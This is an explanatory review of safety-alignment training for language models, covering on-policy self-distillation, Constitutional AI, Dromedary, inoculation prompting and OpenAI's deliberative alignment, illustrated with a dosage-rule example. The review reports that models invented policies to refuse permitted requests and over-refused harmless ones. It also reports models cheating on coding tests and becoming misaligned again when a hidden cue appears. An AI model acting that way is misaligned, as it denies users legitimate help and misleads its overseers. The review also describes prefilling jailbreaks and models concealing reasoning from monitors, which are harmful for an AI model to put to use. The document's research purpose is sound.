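Training a model to refuse harmful requests often makes it worse at unrelated work such as mathematics or programming, a loss researchers call the safety tax. They usually attribute it partly to safety examples that come from people or other models, whose reasoning differs from the model's own. ThinkSafe, an off-policy method from January 2026, therefore has a model write its own safe answers under an instruction to refuse, then fine-tunes the model on those answers.

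*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this leaves a second cause in place. Even answers the model wrote itself are fixed before training starts, so the model imitates old text and gets no correction on what it writes during training. In the paper's on-policy alternative, OPSA, a frozen copy of the model acts as the teacher and scores each token of the student's answers, as in on-policy context distillation.

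The teacher's context depends on whether the request is harmful. For a harmful request, the context says "Your only allowed action is to refuse" and rules out partial help. For a benign one, it says that the request is safe and that the model must not refuse or add disclaimers. Without the second context, the student would mostly learn to refuse.

OPSA's teacher is quite unlike one that reads a real policy, because labels in the training data identify the harmful requests and the teacher never has to classify them. Clause 12 would require the teacher to distinguish an ordinary dosage question from a dangerous one, and to give the leaflet range in both cases.

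Fu and colleagues then examined where in an answer the safety prompt makes a difference. They took 500 answers that Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, had given to harmful requests, and measured how far apart the teacher's and the model's probabilities were at each token. The gap peaked within the first 10 tokens and had faded after about 30. It was especially large at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly", and at formatting such as a title.

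A model that has written "Certainly! Here is" will probably go on to comply, but ordinary fine-tuning gives each of those opening tokens no more weight than any of the hundreds that follow. After ThinkSafe training, the model still differed noticeably from the teacher in the opening tokens, while the OPSA model was much closer. This is partly expected, since OPSA trains directly on this kind of gap.

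Prefilling attacks are a better test because they target the opening of an answer. The attacker supplies the first words of a harmful answer, and the model continues from there. On DeepSeek's R1-Distill-1.5B, the attack success rate was 53% before safety training, 14% after ThinkSafe and 4% after OPSA, and OPSA had the lower rate on all five models tested. Against an attack in which another model keeps rewriting the request based on the model's answers, OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five. OPSA's advantage is therefore clearest against prefilling attacks, as the early-token account predicts.

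The next table gives the main results, with ThinkSafe as the off-policy method. Harmful answers and over-refusal are percentages averaged over several tests, and reasoning is an average score on mathematics, science and programming. Before safety training, all five models refused fewer than 2% of harmless requests.

| Model | Harmful answers: before / off-policy / on-policy | Over-refusal: off-policy / on-policy | Reasoning: before / off-policy / on-policy |
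|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

Averaged over the five models, the safety tax on reasoning was about 3.5 points with ThinkSafe and 0.4 points with OPSA. Most of this improvement came from one programming test and one set of science questions, while scores on the two mathematics tests improved by only 1 or 2 points. Qwen3-1.7B had the biggest fall in harmful answers relative to ThinkSafe, but its over-refusal more than doubled.

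The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of on-policy training as neatly as Fu and colleagues suggest. ThinkSafe trains on single sampled tokens, while OPSA uses the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which carry more information and could account for some of the gain.

### Choosing what the teacher reads

OPSA only works if the context actually changes the teacher's behavior. Fu and colleagues measure this with the teacher flip rate, the share of harmful requests for which adding the context turns the frozen model's unsafe answer into a safe one:

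$$\mathrm{TFR}(c) = \frac{\text{requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ and safely with } c}{\text{all harmful requests}}$$

Computing the flip rate takes no training. The team had GPT-5.5 write 30 candidate contexts that varied in length, strictness and style, and chose the one with the highest flip rate. On Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen context flipped 78% of answers, compared with 11% for a single sentence asking a "responsible model" never to comply.

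Three models were trained with three contexts each to test whether the flip rate predicts the result of training. In every model, the higher the flip rate, the fewer harmful answers the model gave after training. This is encouraging, but three contexts per model is limited evidence.

Over-refusal rose with the flip rate in the appendix figures from Fu and colleagues, although they report that it did not. Qwen3-0.6B refused 0.3% of one set of harmless requests with the weakest context and about 24% with the strongest, and the other two models show the same trend. The size of the effect varied a lot with the mix of training data, and these runs used only 96 harmful requests, so the effect may be smaller in a full training run.

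The flip rate also counts a flat refusal as a complete success, which is a drawback for anyone distilling a written policy. The winning context forbids even "a safer or educational version" of the answer. A developer who chose between drafts of Clause 12 by flip rate alone could end up with the draft that never mentions the leaflet. That choice would lead toward student B before the KL divergence has any effect.

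*Instruct, Not Answer* compared putting the correct answer to each training problem in the teacher's prompt with putting in one short instruction that applied to all of them, such as always using the same name for the same concept. On the dataset used in training, the two did about equally well. On other datasets, the instruction did better in 7 of 8 comparisons, by 4 to 17 points, and students whose teacher saw the correct answers often did worse than students whose teacher had no help.

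Putting the same instructions in the untrained student's prompt mostly didn't help. The teachers were larger models and could apparently use instructions that the student couldn't follow by itself.

A written policy is also a general instruction, so this is weak evidence that distilled policies will carry over to new requests. It is weak because it comes from logic problems with checkable answers and from instructions about formatting. Wen and colleagues' constitution was also a general text, but their student model still became curt and overcautious.

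### When the teacher's corrections stop helping

On-policy training also has a problem that off-policy training doesn't, because the teacher must score the student's bad answers. If the student has already written three paragraphs of a harmful reply, the teacher may give the highest probability to a token that continues it, even when instructed to refuse.

*EOPSA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a teacher could safely finish an answer to a harmful request after an untrained student had written the beginning. This "teacher rescue rate" fell steeply as the student's part got longer. Training on the late tokens of such answers therefore means learning from a teacher that is much less likely to make the answer safe.

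The second fault is that a safety prompt also changes the teacher's style. About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, and over two-thirds of those tokens had no apparent connection with safety. In one example, the teacher favored "handle" where the student had "approach". A student that copies all these differences changes how it writes in general, which may partly explain why its reasoning suffers.

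EOPSA addresses each fault separately. It limits the length of the student's answers to the longest setting at which the teacher still rescues at least 75% of them. In the reported run, the limit was 128 tokens at first and 1,024 from step 50, once the student had improved. EOPSA also trains only on tokens where the difference between teacher and student looks relevant to safety. These include places where the teacher would change direction with "But" while the student continues with "Then", or where either would use a word such as "illegal". Another language model sorts examples into word lists for this filter before training. The filter keeps roughly 2% of the tokens, or 4 to 7 per answer.

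| | Harmful requests handled safely (%): OPSA / EOPSA | Over-refusal (%): OPSA / EOPSA | Reasoning: OPSA / EOPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 88.7 / 91.2 | 10.6 / 6.2 | 59.9 / 61.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7 / 98.1 | 6.4 / 6.2 | 73.6 / 74.3 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 93.4 / 96.1 | 12.6 / 14.6 | 65.7 / 66.7 |

The method ignores nearly all of the text, and its gains are modest. Most of them seem to come from the token filter. On Qwen3-1.7B, plain on-policy distillation handled 83.5% of harmful requests safely. Adjusting the answer length alone raised this to 86.1%, filtering tokens alone to 89.2%, and doing both to 91.2%. Without the filter, a fixed limit of 512 tokens did nearly as well as the adjustable one.

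Another experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that the discarded tokens are relevant to safety. They trained separate models on one category of token at a time. Training only on function words and punctuation raised the safety score from 54% to 76%, and training only on tokens where teacher and student already agreed on the first choice raised it to 79%. The safety-related categories gave far more improvement per token and better reasoning scores, but a model can evidently learn a good deal about refusing from the teacher's use of function words.

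They also tested updating the teacher during plain on-policy distillation. Copying the student's weights into the teacher every 100 steps raised the safety score from 83.5% to 91.6% but lowered the reasoning score from 60.5 to 55.4. Together with Ye and colleagues' results, this favors keeping the teacher frozen, at least if the model will also be used for other tasks.

### Forward KL in practice

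Reverse KL was not the safer choice in either test on actual refusals, contrary to what the example of students A and B suggests. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3-0.6B with each direction and with an equal mixture of the two, which OPSA normally uses. Forward KL left the fewest harmful answers, at 11.8%, compared with 13.6% for reverse KL and 15.4% for the mixture. But it also produced the most over-refusal, at 10.3%, compared with 8.5% for reverse KL and 6.4% for the mixture. Liu and colleagues found that forward KL gave the best average safety and reasoning, and EOPSA uses it.

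The most likely reason is that the teachers differ. In the example, the teacher has two good answers, and reverse KL lets the student drop one. OPSA's teacher is instructed only to refuse, so a student that covers everything the teacher does will also refuse. A teacher given a real policy would be more like the one in the example. The differences in Fu and colleagues' test may also be partly noise, since one would expect a mixture to score between its two components, and this one scored outside that range on both measures.

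Another possible reason is mathematical. Under forward KL, the pressure on any one token's score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which can never be larger than 1. Reverse KL has no such limit, so a few tokens to which the teacher assigns almost no probability can dominate an update. If the teacher's probability of complying in the example fell from 0.02 to one in a million, the pressure on student A to stop complying would grow from 0.84 to 3.2 under reverse KL, but only from 0.38 to 0.40 under forward KL.

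*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) proves that two nearly identical sets of training answers can produce very different reverse-KL updates, with no general limit on how far the updates differ. The theorem doesn't imply that reverse KL is always unstable, or that one source of answers is always better. Ye and colleagues trained successfully with reverse KL, using a frozen teacher and only the student's 256 most likely tokens.

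## Where constitution-based training drops the written principles

Most work on on-policy distillation of written policies dates from 2026. The assistants that first made written principles well known learned from fixed answers or from a judge's scores. Anthropic trained one using a method called Constitutional AI. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, IBM and the University of Massachusetts built another, Dromedary, and Meta distilled safety prompts into Llama 2. All three teams had to remove the policy text from what the student saw at some step, and the student could learn only from what was left.

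A request under Clause 12 can show where that step occurs. A user writes, "The leaflet says two tablets, but I weigh 120 kilos. Can I take four?" The clause requires the model to give the leaflet's range, cite the leaflet and go no higher, because it can't check the user's weight.

### Critique, revision and an AI judge

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, started with a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not to avoid harm. The first stage would treat the tablet question like this:

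1. The helpful model answers with no principle in its prompt. It might write, "At your size, four should be fine."
2. Software adds a request to critique that answer under one principle. If the principle is Clause 12, the model might object that the answer exceeds the leaflet and relies on a weight nobody has checked.
3. A further request has the model rewrite the answer. The new one might read, "The leaflet's limit is two tablets, and I can't recommend more. A pharmacist can suggest what else might help."
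4. The team joins the original question to the rewritten answer and discards everything in between.

Step 4 removes clause 12, the first answer and the critique. A student model, which starts as a plain pretrained model, then learns to give the rewritten answer when shown only the question.

In ordinary context distillation, the teacher model receives the policy before it answers, but in constitution-based training it receives a principle after its first answer. This difference seems to matter little for large models. When Bai and colleagues skipped the critique and asked directly for a rewrite, their larger models had about the same harmlessness scores. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the rewrites were generally less harmful than the first answers.

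How a principle meets a request matters more for a rule like Clause 12. The team wrote 16 principles and drew one at random for each rewrite, with four rewrites per request. If Clause 12 were one of the 16, the chance of drawing it at least once for the tablet question would be

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{15}{16}\right)^4 \approx 0.23$$

In the other 77% of cases, the model would rewrite its answer using only other principles, most of them about harm in general. It might well stop recommending four tablets, but nothing would prompt it to cite the leaflet. Random draws suited Anthropic's list because many of the principles were similar and adding more didn't raise harmlessness scores, but a narrow rule has to be matched to the requests it covers.

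The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The student from the first stage generates two answers to the tablet question. A feedback model receives the question, both answers and one principle, worded as a question about which answer is better. It might give a probability of 0.85 to the answer that keeps to the leaflet and 0.15 to the other. A preference model then learns to predict these probabilities from the conversation and the answers alone, and the student is trained to generate answers that the preference model scores highly. Only the feedback model receives Clause 12. The clause reaches the student as one number per pair of answers, blended with the numbers from 15 other principles and with human ratings of helpfulness.

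Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. After the first stage, the student was less harmful than the helpful model but more harmful than one that Anthropic had trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harm. After the second stage, it was the least harmful of the four and almost never gave evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". Part of its lead comes from Anthropic's new instruction to crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The model trained on human ratings had learned from older data that probably rewarded evasion.

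With too much reinforcement learning, the student became harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile requests. Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. Editing the principles could therefore still change the student's behavior, even though the student never saw them, but each edit required new judgments and more training.

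Constitutional AI also replaced Anthropic's original form of context distillation. Bai and colleagues started their human-feedback models from pretrained models instead of distilled ones, because distillation added little beyond the much larger gains from reinforcement learning. Anthropic has since replaced the short list of principles with Claude's current constitution.

### Rules that the model picks for itself

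Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) let the model choose which principles to apply when they built Dromedary. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, they gave LLaMA-65b, a pretrained model with no training as an assistant, a prompt of about 1,800 tokens containing 16 principles and five worked examples. In each example, the assistant writes "internal thoughts" that name the relevant principles before it answers.

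With Clause 12 among the principles, the model might reason about the tablet question that the user wants to exceed the leaflet's dose, that it can't check a body weight, and that the rule on medication doses applies, before writing its answer. This deals with the problem of random draws, provided the model recognizes which rule fits. As Sun and colleagues acknowledge, however, all the rules have to fit in the prompt together. Constitutional AI avoids that limit by using one principle at a time.

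In the next step, which the team calls principle engraving, they deleted the principles, examples and thoughts, then fine-tuned the original model on about 259,000 requests and answers that it had generated itself. This step would remove Clause 12 from the student's input. Part of the policy remained in every training prompt, which still opened with a short introduction saying that Dromedary "endeavors to be a helpful, ethical and reliable assistant".

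Deleting the thoughts also removes the reason for the refusal. The student learns to decline four tablets, but it doesn't learn that the user's weight can't be checked unless the answer mentions it. OpenAI's deliberative alignment later kept this kind of reasoning in the training data.

Sun and colleagues report that the engraved model beat the prompted one on alignment tests, and they credit generalization from training directly on good answers. But its answers were too short, and it sometimes recited an encyclopedia passage without addressing the question. The team therefore added a step called verbose cloning, which is context distillation of a second text. They gave the engraved model a long prompt describing an assistant that writes detailed answers, collected about 359,000 of its responses, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of LLaMA-65b on them without the prompt.

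The final Dromedary thus learned from the engraved model, which had learned from a model that had the principles in its prompt. If the engraved model had not learned to cite the leaflet, the final model would have had no way to recover that part of Clause 12, and might have written three paragraphs about painkillers without the citation.

The table gives some of the results. Its first five rows show how often a model favored the better of two answers on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

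| Score (%) | LLaMA-65b | After principle engraving | After verbose cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 71 | 91 | 91 |
| Helpful | 83 | 86 | 85 |
| Honest | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Other | 84 | 88 | 81 |
| Overall | 77 | 85 | 83 |
| Written answers: truthful | 57 | 74 | 72 |
| Written answers: truthful and informative | 53 | 57 | 61 |

Engraving mainly improved harmlessness. Verbose cloning made written answers more informative but lowered some other scores, which Sun and colleagues call a "verbose tax". Longer answers also left Dromedary well behind ChatGPT in GPT-4's ratings of open-ended replies.

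These scores were measured with some policy text still in the prompt. For the test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the team used a prompt in which the assistant promises to "promote user safety, adhere to moral principles" and discourage harmful requests. The plain LLaMA model got the same prompt, so the 20-point gain in harmlessness is still good evidence that training had an effect beyond that of the prompt, but it doesn't show how Dromedary would have behaved with an empty prompt.

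The successor, Dromedary-2, started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and used better worked examples, which made verbose cloning unnecessary. *SALMON* (2023) describes the next stage, reinforcement learning with a reward model that follows written principles. In that stage, as in Constitutional AI, only the model that judges responses is given the principles, not the model being trained.

### Filtering the distilled answers

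Meta applied context distillation late, to a model that had already gone through supervised safety training and reinforcement learning from human ratings. According to *Llama 2* (2023), the team put a "safety preprompt" in front of adversarial requests, had the model answer, and fine-tuned it on those answers with the preprompt removed. A typical preprompt was "You are a safe and responsible assistant", and the team generated variations automatically by swapping in adjectives such as "respectful" or "wise".

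A preprompt like that gives no guidance on tablets, so Meta also wrote answer templates for particular kinds of risk and used human annotators' labels to match the templates to requests. The tablet question would fall under "unqualified advice", which includes medical advice, and Clause 12 could serve as that category's template. The model would read the template before answering the question, but the training example would keep only the question and the answer.

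Meta's safety reward model gave higher scores to answers written with a template than to those written with a generic preprompt, but a higher score didn't guarantee that the model had followed the template. In Meta's example, a user asks for a guide claiming that the moon landing was fake. The template instructs the model to refute the misinformation immediately and supply evidence. With the template, the model declines and recommends fact-checking but never says that the landing happened, although it does say so with the generic preprompt.

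Distillation also made some answers worse. When the model's original answer was already good, the preprompt could push it toward vague, generic warnings. On ordinary requests it caused more false refusals, so Meta used it only on adversarial ones. Even there, the team kept a distilled answer $y_c$ to a request $x$ only if the safety reward model $R$ preferred it to the original answer $y$:

$$R(x, y_c) > R(x, y)$$

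This filter kept the improvements on requests the model had handled badly and limited the damage on the rest. It would be less reliable for Clause 12. Suppose the original answer to the tablet question gives the leaflet's range and declines to go higher, while the distilled answer only advises seeing a doctor. The first answer follows the clause better, but the reward model might score the second higher because it was trained on the choices of annotators who picked the safest answer under Meta's guidelines. A judge model with the clause in its prompt would be more likely to choose the first.

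Meta reported that false refusals became more common as it added safety data. They were rare on ordinary requests, at about 0.05%, but much more common on 210 harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one for a "Christmas Crack" recipe. Those figures cover all the safety data, so they don't isolate the effect of distillation. The finished model also broke Meta's safety rules relatively often on unqualified advice, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer.

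The finished model's safety results can't isolate the effect of distillation either. Meta had distilled safety prompts into the weights, but according to *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), it ran all the evaluations in its report with a safety prompt in place and later released that prompt as the default. Researchers who distill safety prompts have since moved toward on-policy methods such as OPSA.

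### What happens when the text stays in

If Clause 12 stayed in the prompt during training, the student could read the rule next to a correct answer. But when Wang and colleagues tried this with their image policies, performance was close to random once they removed the policy. Later work on a technique called inoculation prompting helps explain why.

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait from its training data. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the trait, and removes the prompt afterwards. Two teams published the idea in October 2025, both under the title *Inoculation Prompting*. In the simplest experiment, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to math problems written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model normally learned both habits. When the team put "You always speak in Spanish"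 in front of every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English, though often still in capitals. When the prompt was about capitals instead, the model stopped using capitals but often still answered in Spanish.

Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure to change the model in general. For Clause 12, suppose a whole answer counts as a single choice, and the student answers the tablet question correctly with probability 0.3 without the clause in its prompt and 0.9 with it. The training penalty, $-\ln p$, is 1.20 without the clause and 0.11 with it. The pressure to make the answer more likely, $1-p$, falls from 0.7 to 0.1. Leaving the clause in the prompt therefore removes six-sevenths of the pressure, and the remaining pressure can teach the student to use the clause better when it is present.

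The better a model follows a policy in its prompt, the less it should therefore learn from training with that policy in the prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *Inoculation Prompting*. They measured how strongly various prompts elicited a bad habit before training, such as flattery or writing code that passes only the visible test. The prompts that elicited the habit most strongly also tended to be best at keeping it out of the trained model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases.

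The fifth case suggests a second mechanism. None of the prompts made the pretrained model Qwen2-7B cheat on coding problems before training, yet they still reduced cheating afterwards, which lower surprise can hardly explain. Perhaps the model learned to cheat only when the prompt was present.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by repeating several of the experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus. One of their setups is a kind of context distillation, in which a model wrote answers under an instruction to be both French and playful, and a student trained on those answers with a different prompt. When every training request began with the same instruction to be playful, the student lost both traits once the instruction was removed, even though the instruction was meant to suppress only playfulness. An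 irrelevant sentence in place of the instruction had the same effect. When training used thousands of different wordings of the playful instruction, the student kept most of the French.

A fixed text can therefore become a cue for everything the student learns alongside it, whatever the text is about. The effect isn't universal, since irrelevant prompts suppressed nothing on the Spanish and capitals data. The prompt's meaning also matters. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a test on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad habit makes a model behave badly in general. Prompts that asked for the bad trait reduced it more than placebo prompts did, and the strongest cut the rate from about 7% to 0.3% or less.

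A policy text would probably act in both ways, because it prescribes the behavior in the training answers and would be the same on every example. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) found that inoculation works better with a smaller set of prompts, and a single policy document is the smallest possible set.

The experiments also show that a suppressed trait may remain in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that inoculated models could appear well behaved in standard tests but become broadly misaligned again when the prompt contained a particular cue. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), the cue was an invented token, and even a prompt that negated it often triggered the bad behavior. By analogy, a student trained with Clause 12 in view might pass every test that included the clause, then recommend four tablets to a user when the clause was absent from the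 conversation.

This inference extends findings about unwanted traits to wanted ones, and most of those findings come from supervised fine-tuning. Leaving the text in may not block learning completely, since Wichers and colleagues saw signs that inoculation weakens with longer training. The opposite experiment still supports the inference. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* reports that generating answers under a prompt that encourages misbehavior, then removing the prompt before updating the model, strongly induces the misbehavior. Context distillation also removes the prompt before the update, in its case to train in a policy.

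Even one line left in the training prompts could make the model's behavior depend on it. In several of Riché and Warncke's experiments, training with one neutral system prompt and testing with another weakened what the model appeared to have learned. Dromedary's developers kept its "helpful, ethical and reliable" introduction in every training prompt, and the prompts they published for using the model contain the same words, so some of its good behavior may have depended on them.

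## Training a model to reason about a policy it no longer sees

Dromedary's developers deleted the model's "internal thoughts" along with its principles, so the student learned answers without the reasoning behind them. In December 2024 OpenAI published a method called deliberative alignment, which deletes the policy text but keeps the reasoning. OpenAI used it to train its o-series reasoning models, starting with o1. The student never has the policy in its prompt, but it trains on reasoning traces that quote and apply the policy, so the training data still contains part of the text.

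### From a labelled request to a scored answer

Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), who developed the method at OpenAI, started from a reasoning model that the company had trained only to be helpful, with no safety data. They also had a set of requests labelled by safety category, and a policy text for each category. If Clause 12 were the text for medical advice, the question about taking four tablets would go through these steps:

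1. Software reads the label on the request, "medical advice", and puts Clause 12 in the system prompt with an instruction to consult it.
2. The helpful model writes a trace and an answer. The trace might run: "The user wants double the leaflet's dose because of their weight. The policy on medication doses rules that out whatever the reason, since I can't check a weight. So I give the leaflet's range and cite it."
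3. A judge model, which also has Clause 12 in its prompt, scores the trace and the answer. The team discards examples with low scores.
4. The team removes Clause 12 from the surviving examples and fine-tunes the helpful model to produce the trace and the answer from the bare question.
5. In reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned student writes its own traces and answers to safety requests, again without the clause. The judge scores the answers against Clause 12, and training makes high-scoring ones more probable.

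Guan and colleagues describe steps 1 to 4 as context distillation. In Snell and colleagues' terms, the answer extractor keeps the teacher's reasoning instead of discarding it. People wrote the policies but did not write or label any of the answers.

| Step | Model at work | Policy in its prompt? | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | Helpful model | Yes | Writes it |
| Filtering | Judge | Yes | Scores it with the answer |
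| Fine-tuning | Student | No | Learns to reproduce it |
| Reinforcement learning | Student | No | Writes its own |
| Scoring those answers | Judge | Yes | Doesn't see it |

The judge needs the policy to distinguish an answer that follows Clause 12 from one that is merely cautious, which Meta's reward model cannot do. During filtering, it makes sense for the judge to read the trace too, because the student will be trained on it. If an example has the right answer but misstates Clause 12, the student would learn the misstatement.

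OpenAI excludes the reasoning trace from scoring during reinforcement learning. If the reward depended on the trace, the model might learn to conceal reasoning that loses points, which would make traces less reliable for catching bad behavior. The drawback is that a good answer gets full reward even when the reasoning behind it is bad. A student that declined four tablets because the user seemed rude, but still gave the leaflet's range, would score as well as one that had reasoned from the clause.

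Reinforcement learning also deals with exposure bias, since the student trains on traces it wrote itself.

Step 1 relies on a category label that isn't available once the model is in use, because ChatGPT users don't tag their questions "medical advice". To supply the policy at that point, a developer would have to run a classifier first or put every category's policy in the prompt. The student instead has to work out in its trace which rule applies.

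### What the trace adds

Let $x$ be the request, $z$ the trace and $y$ the answer. The fine-tuning loss for one example splits into two parts:

$$-\log p_\theta(z, y \mid x) = -\log p_\theta(z \mid x) - \log p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

The term with $z$ alone measures how well the student produces the trace from the bare request. The teacher's trace includes what Clause 12 requires and the student's prompt doesn't, so the student can't make this term small without learning something about the clause. The term with $y$ measures how well the student produces the answer from the trace. Distilling only the answers trains just $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, which gives the student no direct training on the reasoning between request and answer.

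This matters most for refusals, because they all look alike. A student that sees only the refusals has to infer from the requests where one rule stops and the next begins, and OpenAI blames such inference for inefficient training and badly placed boundaries. Traces include the rules and the fact in the request that triggered each one. They also make up most of the training signal, at least by volume. If a trace has 400 tokens and its answer has 40, about 91% of the tokens the student learns from are reasoning.

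A rival explanation of why traces help is that the model already has the knowledge it needs but fails to use it. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) gives this as the reason models trained on plain refusals do badly on kinds of attack missing from their training. Its method also trains on reasoning written to follow guidelines, but more to draw out "latent safety knowledge" than to teach a new text. This explanation seems plausible for a ban on helping with weapons, since any large model has been trained on plenty of text about why weapons are dangerous. It is less plausible for the part of Clause 12 about citing the leaflet, which a model couldn't guess.

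Training on reasoning seems to change more than the wording of the output. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared plain fine-tuning with fine-tuning on reasoning in three open models of 8 or 9 billion parameters, and found that the training method, not just the safety data, determined how a model computes a refusal internally.

### Results for o1

Guan and colleagues tested o1 against GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared how well each model resisted jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a public set of attacks, with how willingly it answered the harmless but alarming-looking questions in XSTest, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" The o1 models improved on the best trade-off then available between the two. The StrongREJECT score is demanding because it counts only the most effective tenth of the jailbreak techniques for each request.

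OpenAI (2024) gave more detailed figures in the system card it published with o1 that December. An automated grader checked whether the model's answers to harmful requests were safe under OpenAI's policy and whether the model answered harmless requests.

| Share of good answers (%) | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, standard set | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, harder set | 71.3 | 92 |
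| Toxic conversations with real users | 94.5 | 98 |
| Harmless requests, standard set | 91 | 93 |
| Harmless requests, XSTest | 92.4 | 94 |
| Harmful requests with an image | 99 | 96 |
| Harmless requests with an image | 48 | 96 |

On the harder set, unsafe answers fell from about 29% to 8%. The gain on XSTest was small, and the earlier o1-preview had scored higher, at 97.6%. With images, GPT-4o had refused about half of the harmless requests, while o1 refused very few but gave slightly more unsafe answers.

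These results compare whole models from 2024. o1 differs from GPT-4o in reasoning ability and much else besides safety training, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from deliberative alignment. The grader also applied OpenAI's own policy, which is fair to GPT-4o but would be less fair to a model from another company.

Guan and colleagues' stage ablations, which looked at the parts of the pipeline separately, are better evidence on that question. They concluded that fine-tuning on the traces gives the model "a strong prior" for reasoning about safety, and that reinforcement learning then refines the reasoning. This is roughly what one would expect from the design, since the policy's content enters through the traces and the judge's scores correct how the student uses it.

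Anthropic has since used the fine-tuning stage alone as a baseline for a different method, in tests of misaligned behavior by AI agents. Misalignment fell from 68% to 48% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 14% in Qwen3-32B. Qwen3 was already a reasoning model and Qwen2.5 was not, which may be why training on the traces helped Qwen3 much more. These figures don't measure the full method, which also includes reinforcement learning.

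In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Zvi Mowshowitz found the jailbreak results better than he would have predicted, but noted that people had designed those jailbreaks against models without this training. New attacks, he wrote, would target the chain of thought. He worried more about relying on the method as a main strategy, because it teaches a model to follow the written rules more carefully, which helps only if the rules are right and the model was already inclined to apply them as their writers intended.

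A model that reasons about rules from memory can also invent one. OpenAI used a monitor to check about 102,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers to synthetic ChatGPT prompts. It flagged 91 of them (0.09%) in which the model withheld information because of a policy that doesn't exist. The monitor was imperfect, with 92% accuracy on a small test set. In one case, a user wanted a study plan for a university application. The model's reasoning drifted from admissions essays to academic cheating, then concluded "It's doping", and the model refused. Without the actual policy in its prompt, it couldn't check whether the rule existed.

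### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI also trained o3 with deliberative alignment. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, it applied the method beyond content policies, to reduce covert actions by o3 and o4-mini. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), OpenAI also used the method on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model, so outside researchers can examine the weights of a model trained this way.

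The largest revision came with GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe a weakness in o3, which was trained to either comply or refuse. They asked it twice for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. It answered fully when the request was worded as an engineering problem, but flatly refused when the wording was a little more suspicious. In the second case, the model had reasoned about its policy, but its reasoning focused on the user's apparent intent, which a user can disguise.

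For GPT-5, OpenAI kept the pipeline and changed what the teacher and the judge look for. The teacher now chooses among a direct answer, a "safe completion" that stays general enough to be harmless, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores safety against the policy and another scores helpfulness, both from 0 to 1 and both from the request and the final answer only. The reward is their product:

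$$r = h \cdot s$$

Invented scores for the tablet question show the effect. Agreeing to four tablets might get $h = 1$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal might get $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.1. Giving the leaflet's range and suggesting a pharmacist, as Clause 12 calls for, might get $h = 0.8$ and $s = 1$, for a reward of 0.8.

OpenAI also rewrote part of the policy text. It changed the criterion in the rules on illicit behavior from whether the user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing to whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm.

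To test the change, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They ran both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests (those with both legitimate and harmful uses) and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers to malicious requests scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that difference comes from the scale itself, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and a refusal with some safety education scores 2.

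### An open version with 1,000 examples

OpenAI released neither its category policies nor its training data. *STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) built a public equivalent of the fine-tuning stage, using requests from existing safety datasets and a different teacher, DeepSeek-R1.

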